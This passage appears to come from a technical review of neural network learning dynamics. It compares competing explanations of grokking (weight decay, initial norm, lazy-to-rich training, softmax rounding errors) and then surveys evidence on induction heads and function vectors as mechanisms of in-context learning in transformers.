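**Data size.** *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) extended critical data size to language models and found that the threshold rises with model size. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained an 11,856-parameter transformer to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10. None of ten runs generalized when trained on about 8% of the table, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. Ootani compares this threshold to the critical data size. The match is loose because the runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs, so they cannot distinguish networks that would never generalize from those that needed more time. The threshold also depended mainly on the number of possible answers,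 which the efficiency theory does not address.

The same problem affects a claimed counterexample. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 107 to match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The new networks generalized with 20% of the addition table, although ordinary training failed at 25% or less. But Varma and colleagues saw networks generalize with as little as 12% after millions of epochs, so 20% is probably not below the critical size as they define it. The first network's output probabilities also carry more information than the correct answers alone. The more relevant finding is that the new networks generalized without weight decay and while their parameter norm was rising, which supports the objection that weight decay cannot be the whole explanation.

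**Weight decay.** In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained networks on half of the table for arithmetic modulo 97. Almost none grokked when weight decay was below about 0.016. This does not contradict the ungrokking result, because weak weight decay acts slowly and Verma used a fixed training length. The time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2, as the theory suggests.

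Another of Verma's results is harder to reconcile with the theory. Of 20 networks trained for 20,000 epochs, 4 lost their ability to generalize, although their training data had not changed. With half the table available, the general circuit should have remained the more efficient one. The theory describes the state training should reach, but does not explain what could make a network leave it afterward.

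**Parameter norm and timing.** If the general circuit is more efficient, the parameter norm should fall as it takes over. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found a lower norm at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a real delay between the two. Networks whose norm shrank faster also grokked sooner. This is weak evidence that the general circuit is more efficient, since weight decay tends to shrink parameters whichever circuit the network uses.

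Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened on the norm directly. They first measured the norm at which a network normally groks, then trained new networks while holding the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of that value. The networks still grokked, but the time they took followed

time to grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

Raising the held norm from 1.0 to 1.1 times the usual value therefore roughly doubles the time. Under the efficiency theory, a possible reason is that with more norm available, the memorizing circuit can already make the training loss very small, so the network gains little by switching to the generalizing one. But Truong and colleagues measured the exponent and did not derive it. It was about twice as large in a network with attention, and layers that rescale a network's internal values changed the effect.

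**Learning speed.** The third ingredient implies that the delay should disappear if a network memorizes slowly enough. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) tested this by measuring how long transformers of many sizes took to learn modular division and, separately, how long they took to memorize an equivalent amount of random data. Small models generalized without delay even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set. Consistent delays began near the size at which memorizing became faster than learning division, though with a systematic offset.

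The time a model took to memorize the data depended mainly on how much of its capacity the data would fill. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, memorizing takes about 37 epochs if the data would fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half. Song and Ye fitted such formulas for moduli up to 139 and extrapolated to larger ones, which have larger tables. The formulas implied that no model of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. At 197 and 199, both outside the fitted range, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. They do not regard 168 as an exact boundary.

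These formulas still rely on measuring how slow the general circuit is. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) derives the length of the delay mathematically for a much simpler model. It also shows that the starting parameters, signal strength, weight decay and amount of data can produce similar-looking curves through different mechanisms.

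## Grokking: competing accounts and where it occurs

The circuit efficiency theory explains grokking mainly through weight decay, but networks can also grok without it, and even while their parameter norm is rising. Several other accounts explain some of these cases, and each involves a factor that researchers can change to lengthen, shorten or remove the delay.

### Large initial parameters

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trained networks while holding the parameter norm at various fixed values. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero above a certain value. When training data were scarce, the test loss was U-shaped, and only networks with intermediate norms generalized well.

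Suppose training starts at a norm w₀ far above this range. The network soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, and from then on the training loss hardly moves the parameters. Weight decay of strength λ slowly shrinks the norm toward w_c, the value at which the network generalizes. This shrinking is exponential, so

delay ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/λ

Halving the weight decay should double the delay. So should raising the starting norm from 10 to 100 times w_c.

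Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another of the same design. When the learning network started at twice the usual norm, the number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not change. When it started at half the usual norm, there was no delay.

Networks can also be made to grok on other tasks. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 60,000 and larger starting parameters than usual, a network fit its training set quickly and generalized much later. With 1,000 film reviews and starting parameters six times the usual size, a network overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, though not sharply. A network that predicted a property of molecules showed delayed generalization even without weight decay, a case the formula does not cover.

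Networks trained on arithmetic grok from ordinary initial weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with a good representation of the numbers needs a smaller weight norm than one with a random representation, so ordinary initial weights are effectively too large. In support, they almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task by holding the weight norm at a small value.

However, Truong and colleagues later found that networks still grok when their norm is fixed, so grokking does not require a falling norm. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, make the more basic objection that, in many networks, multiplying every parameter by the same positive number rescales the logits without changing any answer. The norm must therefore matter by affecting which solution training finds. *What Can Grokking Teach Us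 About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between norm and delay as unclear.

### From fixed features to learned features

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network groks when it first fits its training data lazily and only later learns features that suit the task. In lazy training, the features that the hidden layers compute stay almost the same, so training amounts to linear regression on random features. This can happen when the network's starting parameters are large, because tiny relative changes to them can be enough to fit the training data. Training is called rich when the features themselves change.

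In Kumar and colleagues' main example, the label is half the square of one weighted sum of D inputs. A general quadratic function of 100 inputs has about 5,000 coefficients, so a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that can learn which weighted sum matters needs only on the order of D. Kumar and colleagues therefore expected grokking at sample sizes between these two scales.

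They trained a network with one hidden layer by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. It first fitted a linear function to the data, which raised the test loss because the true function has no linear part. Its hidden units then gradually aligned with the right weighted sum of the inputs, and the test loss fell. The parameter norm increased during training, so neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm could have caused the delay.

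To test the account, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. A large constant keeps training lazy for longer because small parameter changes have large effects on the output. Lowering the constant shortened the delay and eventually removed it, both in this example and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Lowering the constant also removed the delay in the MNIST experiment from *Omnigrok*, even though the starting norm was unchanged. This suggests that a large starting norm causes grokking by making training lazy.

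*Position* (2025), which studies simplified linear networks, lists other ways to leave the lazy regime, such as enlarging the target values or shrinking the inputs. It attributes grokking to poor initialization.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the task with the same network. They gave random inputs labels that the starting features could represent easily, with difficulty, or hardly at all. The network generalized at once on the easy labels, grokked on the difficult ones, and never generalized on the hardest. The account implies that grokking should disappear if the task becomes either easier or harder for the starting features. Kumar and colleagues do not derive when the transition will occur.

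Lyu and colleagues derive the time for networks with small weight decay whose starting parameters are α times some standard size. Weight decay shrinks the parameters while their direction stays nearly the same. As long as they are large, tiny changes in direction are enough to fit the data. This stops being true at about

time = (ln α)/λ

and the network then has to change its features. This is essentially the formula from *Omnigrok*, but with a reason for the delay. Lyu and colleagues also prove that, for very large α, the transition takes up only a small fraction of the waiting time. In their experiments on addition modulo 97, larger starting parameters and weaker weight decay both postponed the jump. Without weight decay the network still generalized, but gradually.

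This argument does not require the later solution to be better than the earlier one. Lyu and colleagues therefore constructed a classification problem in which the lazy solution generalizes and the later one overfits. As they expected, a simple network reached perfect test accuracy, then lost much of it long afterward. They call this "misgrokking". Like ungrokking, it is a new effect that researchers predicted from a mechanism, but it occurs without a change in the training data.

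### Rounding errors in the softmax

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* attributes failures to grok without weight decay to rounding errors, which arise when the softmax adds numbers of very different sizes.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with three possible answers, where the right answer has a logit of 9 and the other two have logits of −9. To turn these into probabilities, the program computes the sum 1 + 0.000000015 + 0.000000015, which rounds to 1 because a standard 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits. The right answer then gets a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0, so training stops raising its logit, which is called Softmax Collapse.

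In the experiments of *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, generalization stopped when collapse began, and 64-bit numbers postponed both. Deliberately setting the correction for the right answer to zero had a similar effect. The paper also introduces StableMax, which replaces the exponentials in softmax with a function that changes more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 when x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) when x < 0

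With this change, networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 grokked without weight decay, while their parameter norm rose.

StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding, so it could help for reasons other than reducing rounding errors. Barron and colleagues kept the loss function and changed only the arithmetic. They compute the correction for the right answer from the probabilities of the wrong ones, which avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, an ordinary network reached 61% test accuracy and then dropped to 23% when rounding errors set in. The modified version reached 85%. With weight decay, on addition modulo 31, modified networks grokked faster in all five runs. Their generalization was still delayed, so rounding errors can explain why some networks fail to generalize, but not why generalization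 comes late.

The same work settles part of an older dispute over whether grokking depends on spikes in the training loss. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues noticed that test accuracy often jumps when the training loss suddenly spikes, and they called these spikes slingshots. Barron and colleagues attribute them to rounding in Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each correction by a running estimate of the size of recent corrections. While rounding sets corrections to zero, this estimate shrinks. When a correction reappears, Adam divides it by a tiny number and takes a very large step. Fixing the arithmetic removed the spikes but not grokking, so grokking does not require them.

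Barron and colleagues also derived how confident a network should become when trained with both Adam and weight decay. The gap between the right logit and the others should settle near ln(1/ε), where ε is a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its update. The usual value of 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4, slightly above the gap of 16.6 at which 32-bit rounding begins. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the gap settles near 16.1, below that threshold, so ordinary networks avoid the spikes. In runs with corrected arithmetic, the gap matched the formula over many orders of magnitude of ε.

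*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* offers a separate explanation for the delay itself. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by enlarging all its logits, which changes none of its answers. The paper found that training updates increasingly pointed in this direction. It introduced an optimizer, ⊥Grad, that removes the part of each update that only changes the length of the parameter vector. A transformer trained with ⊥Grad learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without weight decay or an initial period of overfitting.

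This is good evidence that rescaling the logits wastes training time. But ⊥Grad also prevents most of the growth in parameter norm, so *Omnigrok* would also predict a shorter delay. The rescaling explanation does account for a difference between loss functions. Squared error penalizes logits that are too large, which may be why the shallow networks of Kumar and colleagues could generalize without weight decay. It is less clear why networks with more hidden layers did not generalize in the same settings.

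### Ridge regression and other models

Grokking can occur even in ridge regression, which has no hidden features to learn. The earlier training example has features (1, 2) and label 5. If the true weights are (1, 2) and the model's weights start at (4, −2), gradient descent moves them in the direction (1, 2) and soon reaches (5, 0), which fits the example. But for a new input (1, 0), the model predicts 5 instead of 1.

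The error lies in the direction (2, −1), which has no effect on the training example. Only weight decay can remove it, by moving the weights slowly through (3, 1) toward (1, 2). If the weights had started at zero, there would have been no error in this direction to remove, and so no delay.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that this happens in general when there are many more parameters than examples. With learning rate η, each step shrinks the leftover part of the starting weights by a factor of only 1 − ηλ. For one common kind of random input, the number of steps before the test error falls to E is at least

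ln[(p − n)ν²/(8pE)] / (2.02ηλ)

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of examples and ν² the variance of the starting weights. Take p = 1,000, n = 100, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and E = 0.01. The model then needs at least 12,000 steps to reach the target on new data, but by a companion formula it fits the training data within about 1,500. Weight decay ten times weaker raises the 12,000 to 120,000 and leaves the 1,500 unchanged.

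In simulations, the delay changed with these quantities much as the bounds imply. But the simulated inputs were so small that always predicting zero would have given a test error of 0.001, well below the target. A model could therefore reach the target without learning anything, and the simulated delay measures how long the model takes to lose its random starting weights. The theorem itself is stronger, since it guarantees an arbitrarily small test error given enough examples.

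Xu and colleagues describe their proof as the first to cover every stage of grokking, from early overfitting to eventual generalization. Lyu and colleagues' general theorem shows only that the late solution meets certain necessary conditions for being the best one. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) extends the two-stage picture to neural networks with small weight decay. These networks quickly fit the data, then drift slowly among solutions that fit equally well.

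Recursive feature machines, which learn features without a neural network or gradient descent, also grok modular arithmetic (Mallinar and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues). This supports the idea that late feature learning can cause grokking, and it rules out any explanation that depends on a particular optimizer.

Whether grokking appears can also depend on the choice of test data. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes a study by Das and colleagues of a linear classifier whose boundary settles quickly in direction but slowly in position. Grokking does not appear on ordinary test data. But if many test examples lie close to the boundary, the late correction to its position changes how they are classified, and test accuracy rises late.

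### Conflicts and different routes

In all these cases, a fast process fits the training data, while a slower one determines performance on new data. The slow process can be the decay of leftover starting weights, as in ridge regression, or the learning of new features, as in the quadratic task. These different processes can produce the same curve, and more than one may occur in the same network. Leon similarly suggests that many accounts describe the same process at different levels.

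The accounts conflict when they claim that something is necessary for grokking. Networks have grokked without weight decay and with a rising weight norm. Ridge regression groks without learning features. A model can also grok without giving up its memorized answers. Leon recounts a 2023 study in which a network memorized deliberately wrong training labels, later became nearly perfect on new examples, and still reproduced the wrong labels.

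In both the circuit-efficiency account and the theory of Lyu and colleagues, weight decay eventually favors the solution that needs the smallest parameters. They differ on why that solution comes late. In the circuit-efficiency account, the general circuit is slow to learn, whereas Lyu and colleagues argue that large starting parameters keep the features nearly fixed. Both theories could explain ungrokking, but a switch from lazy to rich training does not by itself explain why a network would abandon features it has already learned.

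Researchers also disagree about the nature of the transition. Rubin and colleagues (2024) describe hidden units switching abruptly to a new state, and compare this to a first-order phase transition such as water freezing. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that networks cross no barrier before they generalize, which would rule out a strict version of that comparison.

### Grokking and double descent as one phenomenon

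In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023), Davies, Langosco and Krueger propose that both phenomena arise because networks learn different patterns at different speeds. A network might first learn patterns that fit only the training set and later learn ones that generalize. They suggest that increasing a network's size can have the same effect as training it for longer. They therefore looked for grokking across model sizes and found an example, in which networks could fit the training set well before they were large enough to generalize.

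One objection is that "learned at different speeds" only restates the observation, without explaining why some patterns take longer to learn. The reply is that grouping two cases is still useful. Someone who notices that bricks and rocks both fall, and concludes that objects fall, has not explained gravity but has learned something more general.

The reply is fair, but a generalization should lead to new predictions, and grokking across model sizes is weak evidence for this one. Larger networks often learn faster and generalize better in the same number of steps, so one might have expected the result without the theory. The idea is more useful when researchers measure the speeds separately, as Song and Ye did for modular division and memorization. They could then estimate when grokking would disappear.

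The proposal also fits some forms of double descent better than others. Differences in learning speed are a plausible cause when test error falls a second time during a single training run. But the peak in linear regression comes from small singular values and appears even when a formula gives the solution without any training.

### Where grokking occurs

According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. They consider the image and text examples artificial because the networks used started with greatly enlarged parameters.

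Even for arithmetic, grokking depends on how researchers present the problem. Networks usually receive each number as a separate symbol, which makes the examples easy to memorize. When *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead, training and test accuracy rose together. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) report in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* that grokking also weakens as networks have to add more numbers at once, as they had predicted from their analysis.

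The best-known evidence from language-like tasks concerns implicit reasoning, in which a model combines stored facts without writing out the steps. In 2024 Wang and colleagues reported that transformers learned to do this only after training far beyond overfitting. The result shows that grokking can extend beyond arithmetic. Because they trained the models from scratch on artificial facts, it does not show that grokking occurs when companies train large language models on ordinary text.

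Claims about such training are harder to assess. Because a language model usually sees most of its text only once, it may never fit its whole training set. To show grokking, researchers would have to identify specific examples that the model has memorized and a related ability that appears much later. Some use the term more loosely, for late improvement without a jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy. Jeffares and van der Schaar mention networks whose resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, or performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, keeps improving after ordinary test performance has leveled off.

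Grokking is difficult to forecast from the early part of a run. Mallinar and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the test loss predicts it. Kumar and colleagues measure how well the starting features match the task, which can be done before training. A poor match suggests that a delay is possible, but the measure does not give its length.

The formulas for the delay are more useful for comparing runs. If a network with large starting parameters and weak weight decay takes 20,000 steps to generalize, halving the weight decay should raise the number to about 40,000. A researcher still has to observe one complete run before estimating the delay in another.

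## In-context learning: induction heads

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. The first is few-shot learning, which means doing a task from a few examples in the prompt, as Brown and colleagues demonstrated with GPT-3. Researchers usually measure it by a model's accuracy on prompts like "sea → mer, dog → chien, bread →". The second is predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. For example, the last chapter of a novel should be easier to predict than the first, because the names and turns of phrase are familiar by then.

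Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the second sense by comparing a model's loss at two places in a text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call the result the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = average loss on the 50th token − average loss on the 500th token

A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

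Evidence about one sense of in-context learning need not apply to the other. Ten short translation pairs take up roughly 50 tokens. If a model gets better at recognizing a task from such a prompt, its loss may fall equally at the 50th and 500th tokens, leaving the difference between them unchanged. A model that gets better at repeating names from earlier in a text will have a larger token-loss difference, even if it cannot do any new task.

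The two measures behave differently. Olsson and colleagues found a token-loss difference of about 0.4 both in tiny two-layer models and in a model with 13 billion parameters, and it hardly changed after the early part of training. The larger models predicted text better at every position but gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Few-shot accuracy, by contrast, kept rising until the end of training in the models Yin and Steinhardt followed.

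### Copying in two steps

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, discovered a circuit of two attention heads that continues a sequence the model has already seen. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. The circuit predicts C as follows:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before it and copies the identity of the token there. Each token now carries a mark that records its predecessor.
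2. At the last B, a head in a later layer computes a query that matches the mark "after B". Only the C at position 3 has this mark, so the head attends to it.
3. The second head copies the identity of C to the current position, which raises the logit of C as the next token.

| position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | A | B | C | A | B |
| mark from the first head | none | after A | after B | after C | after A |

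The second head is the induction head. The same steps at position 4 would have led from the second A to the B at position 2, which is also the right prediction.

A single head cannot do this. Where a head attends depends on comparing the current token with the information stored at each earlier position. In the first layer, position 3 holds only C, with no record that B came before it. A head in one layer has to add that information before a head in a later layer can use it, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers.

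The rule works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. A head can meet this definition without using the circuit above. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another method, in which the first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends to the next position.

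The circuit should also cause particular mistakes. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that, once a model had formed induction heads, it was worse at predicting "Potter" there but better at completing later occurrences of "Dursleys". They offer this passage as an illustration, but it shows that we could expect some predictions to get worse if we knew the circuit, which we could not infer from the label "in-context learning".

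### Evidence from small models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, even in large models. They counted heads that match similar tokens, as well as identical ones, as induction heads. To test the idea, they analyzed 34 transformers at many points in training and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations.

Their first evidence was that induction heads formed at the same time as the token-loss difference grew. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps the first 1–2% of training for a large model. The overall training loss also dropped faster during this period, leaving a bump in its curve. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

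Induction heads and the change in the loss may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that the model may first learn to combine heads from different layers at this point, which would allow other circuits to form as well. They also had only about 15 snapshots of training for their larger models, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) calls the match between induction heads and the change in the loss an "interesting coincidence" and notes how little researchers knew about why the heads appear when they do.

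The second line of evidence came from changing the architecture. An induction head needs a key that depends on the previous token, and normally an earlier head provides it. Olsson and colleagues built this into the attention mechanism with what they call smeared keys:

new key at position j = w × key at position j + (1 − w) × key at position j − 1

A separate value of w, between 0 and 1, is learned for each head. If w is 0, the key at C in the example describes B, so one head can find C by itself. If induction heads cause the jump in the token-loss difference, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the jump too, and deeper models might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

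With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the jump and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is much better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed something the mechanism depends on. However, smeared keys give every head information about the previous token, which could also help other circuits. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, but say larger models may also use others.

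Their strongest evidence came from removing one head at a time and remeasuring the token-loss difference. In small models without MLPs, almost all of that difference depended on induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training.

Removing most other heads seemed to increase the token-loss difference. A damaged model is worse at ordinary prediction, so there are more tokens that it can get right only by using the context. A higher difference therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

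The ablations are harder to interpret in small models with MLPs. Attention heads and MLPs can work together, so the effect of removing a head may not show how much it contributes by itself. If two heads have similar functions, removing only one may also have little effect. In one six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head even had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others.

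### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues did not do these ablations in their full-scale models. The compute needed to remove every head in turn grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 4/3, so a model with a thousand times as many parameters needs about 10,000 times as much compute.

Instead, they looked for induction heads that did more than copy. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens also helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose translation should come next. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3". Each line paired a month or a color with an animal or a fruit, and the number showed which of the four combinations it was. This head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about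 25% if it had attended equally to all four types.

These heads make it plausible that induction supports more abstract abilities, but Olsson and colleagues picked them as examples. They did not measure how much of the model's overall performance depends on such heads, or remove them to see whether translation failed.

The remaining argument is by extrapolation. The same bump and a similar jump occur at every size above one layer, so the simplest explanation is that the cause is also the same. The main alternative, in their view, is that larger models have room for other circuits made of several heads. If these form at the same time as induction heads, they could together account for more of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as follows:

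| models | induction heads cause some in-context learning | induction heads cause most of it |
|---|---|---|
| small, without MLPs | strong, causal | strong, causal |
| small, with MLPs | strong, causal | medium, causal |
| large | medium, correlational and mechanistic | medium, correlational |

All these ratings concern the second sense of in-context learning, apart from the few examples of abstract heads. The table is not evidence that induction heads cause most few-shot learning, even in small models.

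### Function vectors

Copying alone cannot explain few-shot learning. The prompt "sea → mer, dog → chien, bread →" does not contain the right answer, "pain", so a head that copies tokens literally cannot produce it. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is translation into French, and then translate "bread".

Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) independently found that a model can represent such a task as a single vector, which Todd and colleagues call a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt explain that researchers obtain one by averaging each attention head's output over many prompts for the same task, then adding up the averages for the small set of heads that matter most across many different tasks. If they add this vector to the model's internal state while it processes a different prompt, the model can do the task without any useful examples.

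To choose the heads, researchers first spoil the prompts by shuffling the answers, for instance to "sea → chien, dog → mer, bread →". They then replace one head's output with its average output on good prompts, and measure how much this helps the model produce the right answer:

function-vector score = score of the right answer with the replacement − its score without it

A head with a high score carries information about the task that the spoiled examples no longer provide. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's score over 37 tasks and took the top 2% of heads in each of 12 models. They used the same heads in each model to compute function vectors for 40 tasks, and added the vectors about a third of the way through the model's layers. In most of the models, this restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers. The exception was a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

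Because this experiment is an intervention, it shows more than a correlation between the vector and the task. But function vectors are still an incomplete explanation, which Machamer and colleagues would call a sketch. They show which heads carry the information about a task, but not how the model gets this information from the examples or how later layers use it to turn "bread" into "pain".

### Which heads carry few-shot performance?

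Earlier researchers, including Bansal and colleagues (2023) and Crosbie and Shutova (2024), reported that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt directly compared induction heads with function-vector heads in models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They ranked the heads in each model by the function-vector score described above and by an induction score, which is the share of attention a head gives to the correct earlier token when a sequence of 50 random tokens repeats. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the scores were related, since in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

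To test what each kind of head does, they replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with average values, removing between 1% and 20% of all heads at a time. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, using 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as the earlier studies suggest.

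That damage might have come from the heads that rank highly on both scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. When they kept the top induction heads and removed function-vector heads, accuracy still fell a lot.

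The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks. They selected induction heads by where the heads attend in random text, so it's less surprising if some of these have no effect on few-shot tasks. They used separate tasks to select and test the heads, but that doesn't remove this difference. Leaving the top function-vector heads in place may also hide a contribution from induction, if some of those heads use induction to identify the task. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that induction heads in general carry most few-shot performance in larger models.

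In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have led to a different conclusion about how few-shot learning works.

The results for the token-loss difference were nearly the reverse. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no clear effect beyond what removing random heads had. This fits poorly with the ablations by Olsson and colleagues, which showed a strong effect in small models. However, the methods differ, and the smallest model has only 48 heads, so its "top 2%" is a single head.

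Much of the apparent conflict between the 2022 and 2025 results therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean different things. Olsson and colleagues studied which heads help a model predict tokens later in the context, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly studied which heads help it do a task from examples.

### How the two kinds of head are related

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads in seven models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 out of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads probably cannot explain the first improvements.

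Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. If so, preventing induction heads from forming should delay or weaken function-vector heads. They propose an experiment of this kind but did not run it. Their suggestion also does not explain the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training.

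Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still considerably impairs in-context learning. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that heads whose induction scores fall continue to perform induction, and score lower only because their attention is divided among several functions.

### Repeating patterns in Qwen models

Induction heads matter in larger models when the answer is a continuation that already appears in the prompt. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested this in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They made sequences from random tokens, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about language.

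In a simple version, the sequence consists of the blocks a b c, b c a and c b a, repeated in random order. A plain induction head does badly here because c is followed by a in the second block but by b in the third. To predict the next token, the model has to recognize which block it is in.

All three models learned to predict such sequences from the context. Saanum and colleagues then removed all the induction heads from each model. Accuracy fell to chance in the two smaller models. In the largest, it dropped severely but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

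They also found two kinds of induction head. Those in earlier layers attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, while some in later layers learned to attend only to such tokens from the right kind of block. In ordinary text, the later heads could help predict what follows a word like "San", which might be "Antonio" or "Francisco". In one passage that mentioned both cities, where the context pointed to San Antonio, a later head attended mostly to "Antonio", while an earlier one divided its attention about equally between the two names.

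In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues removed a head that attends to the previous token and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. In the simple two-head circuit, the first head only records the previous token, so without it the induction head should have had trouble finding successors at all. The induction head still found them, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones from the right block. The researchers conclude that the first head also passes on information about the wider context.

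Their findings are compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt. In the repeated sequences, the right answer is usually a token that has already appeared in a similar context, so the model can copy it, whereas a few-shot translation task requires a new word. The effect of removing induction heads should therefore depend on whether a task can be solved by copying, as well as on model size.

### How long an induction head takes to form

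*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) mathematically derives when the circuit will appear in training, which can't be predicted from the circuit alone. The derivation is for a simplified transformer with two attention layers. The model receives N item-label pairs and then has to give the label of one of the items.

Muşat and colleagues proved that, if all the weights start at zero and the data are sufficiently symmetrical, training can change the model in only 19 independent ways, however many parameters it has. In experiments, only three of these mattered for the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching mark, and the third makes the model output the label it has found. When they allowed only these three changes, the head formed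 much as before, but slightly faster.

The three quantities develop in reverse order:

1. The output step comes first, after a time proportional to N. Before training, the model attends equally to everything it can see. The average of all items and labels contains a little of the right label, so passing it on lowers the loss slightly. The more pairs there are, the smaller that share is.
2. The matching step takes a time proportional to N². The first layer has not yet learned to mark labels, but its average gives each label a faint trace of its own item, with a strength of about 1/N. The right label also makes up only about 1/N of the output, so the signal for learning is proportional to 1/N².
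3. The marking step comes last. Once the other two are in place, the model has a strong reason to make the marks clearer.

The total time is therefore proportional to N². An approximate solution of their equations for 100 pairs gives about 70 units of training time for the output step, 10,000 for the matching step and 17,000 for the complete head. With 200 pairs, the complete head takes about 68,000 units, four times as long.

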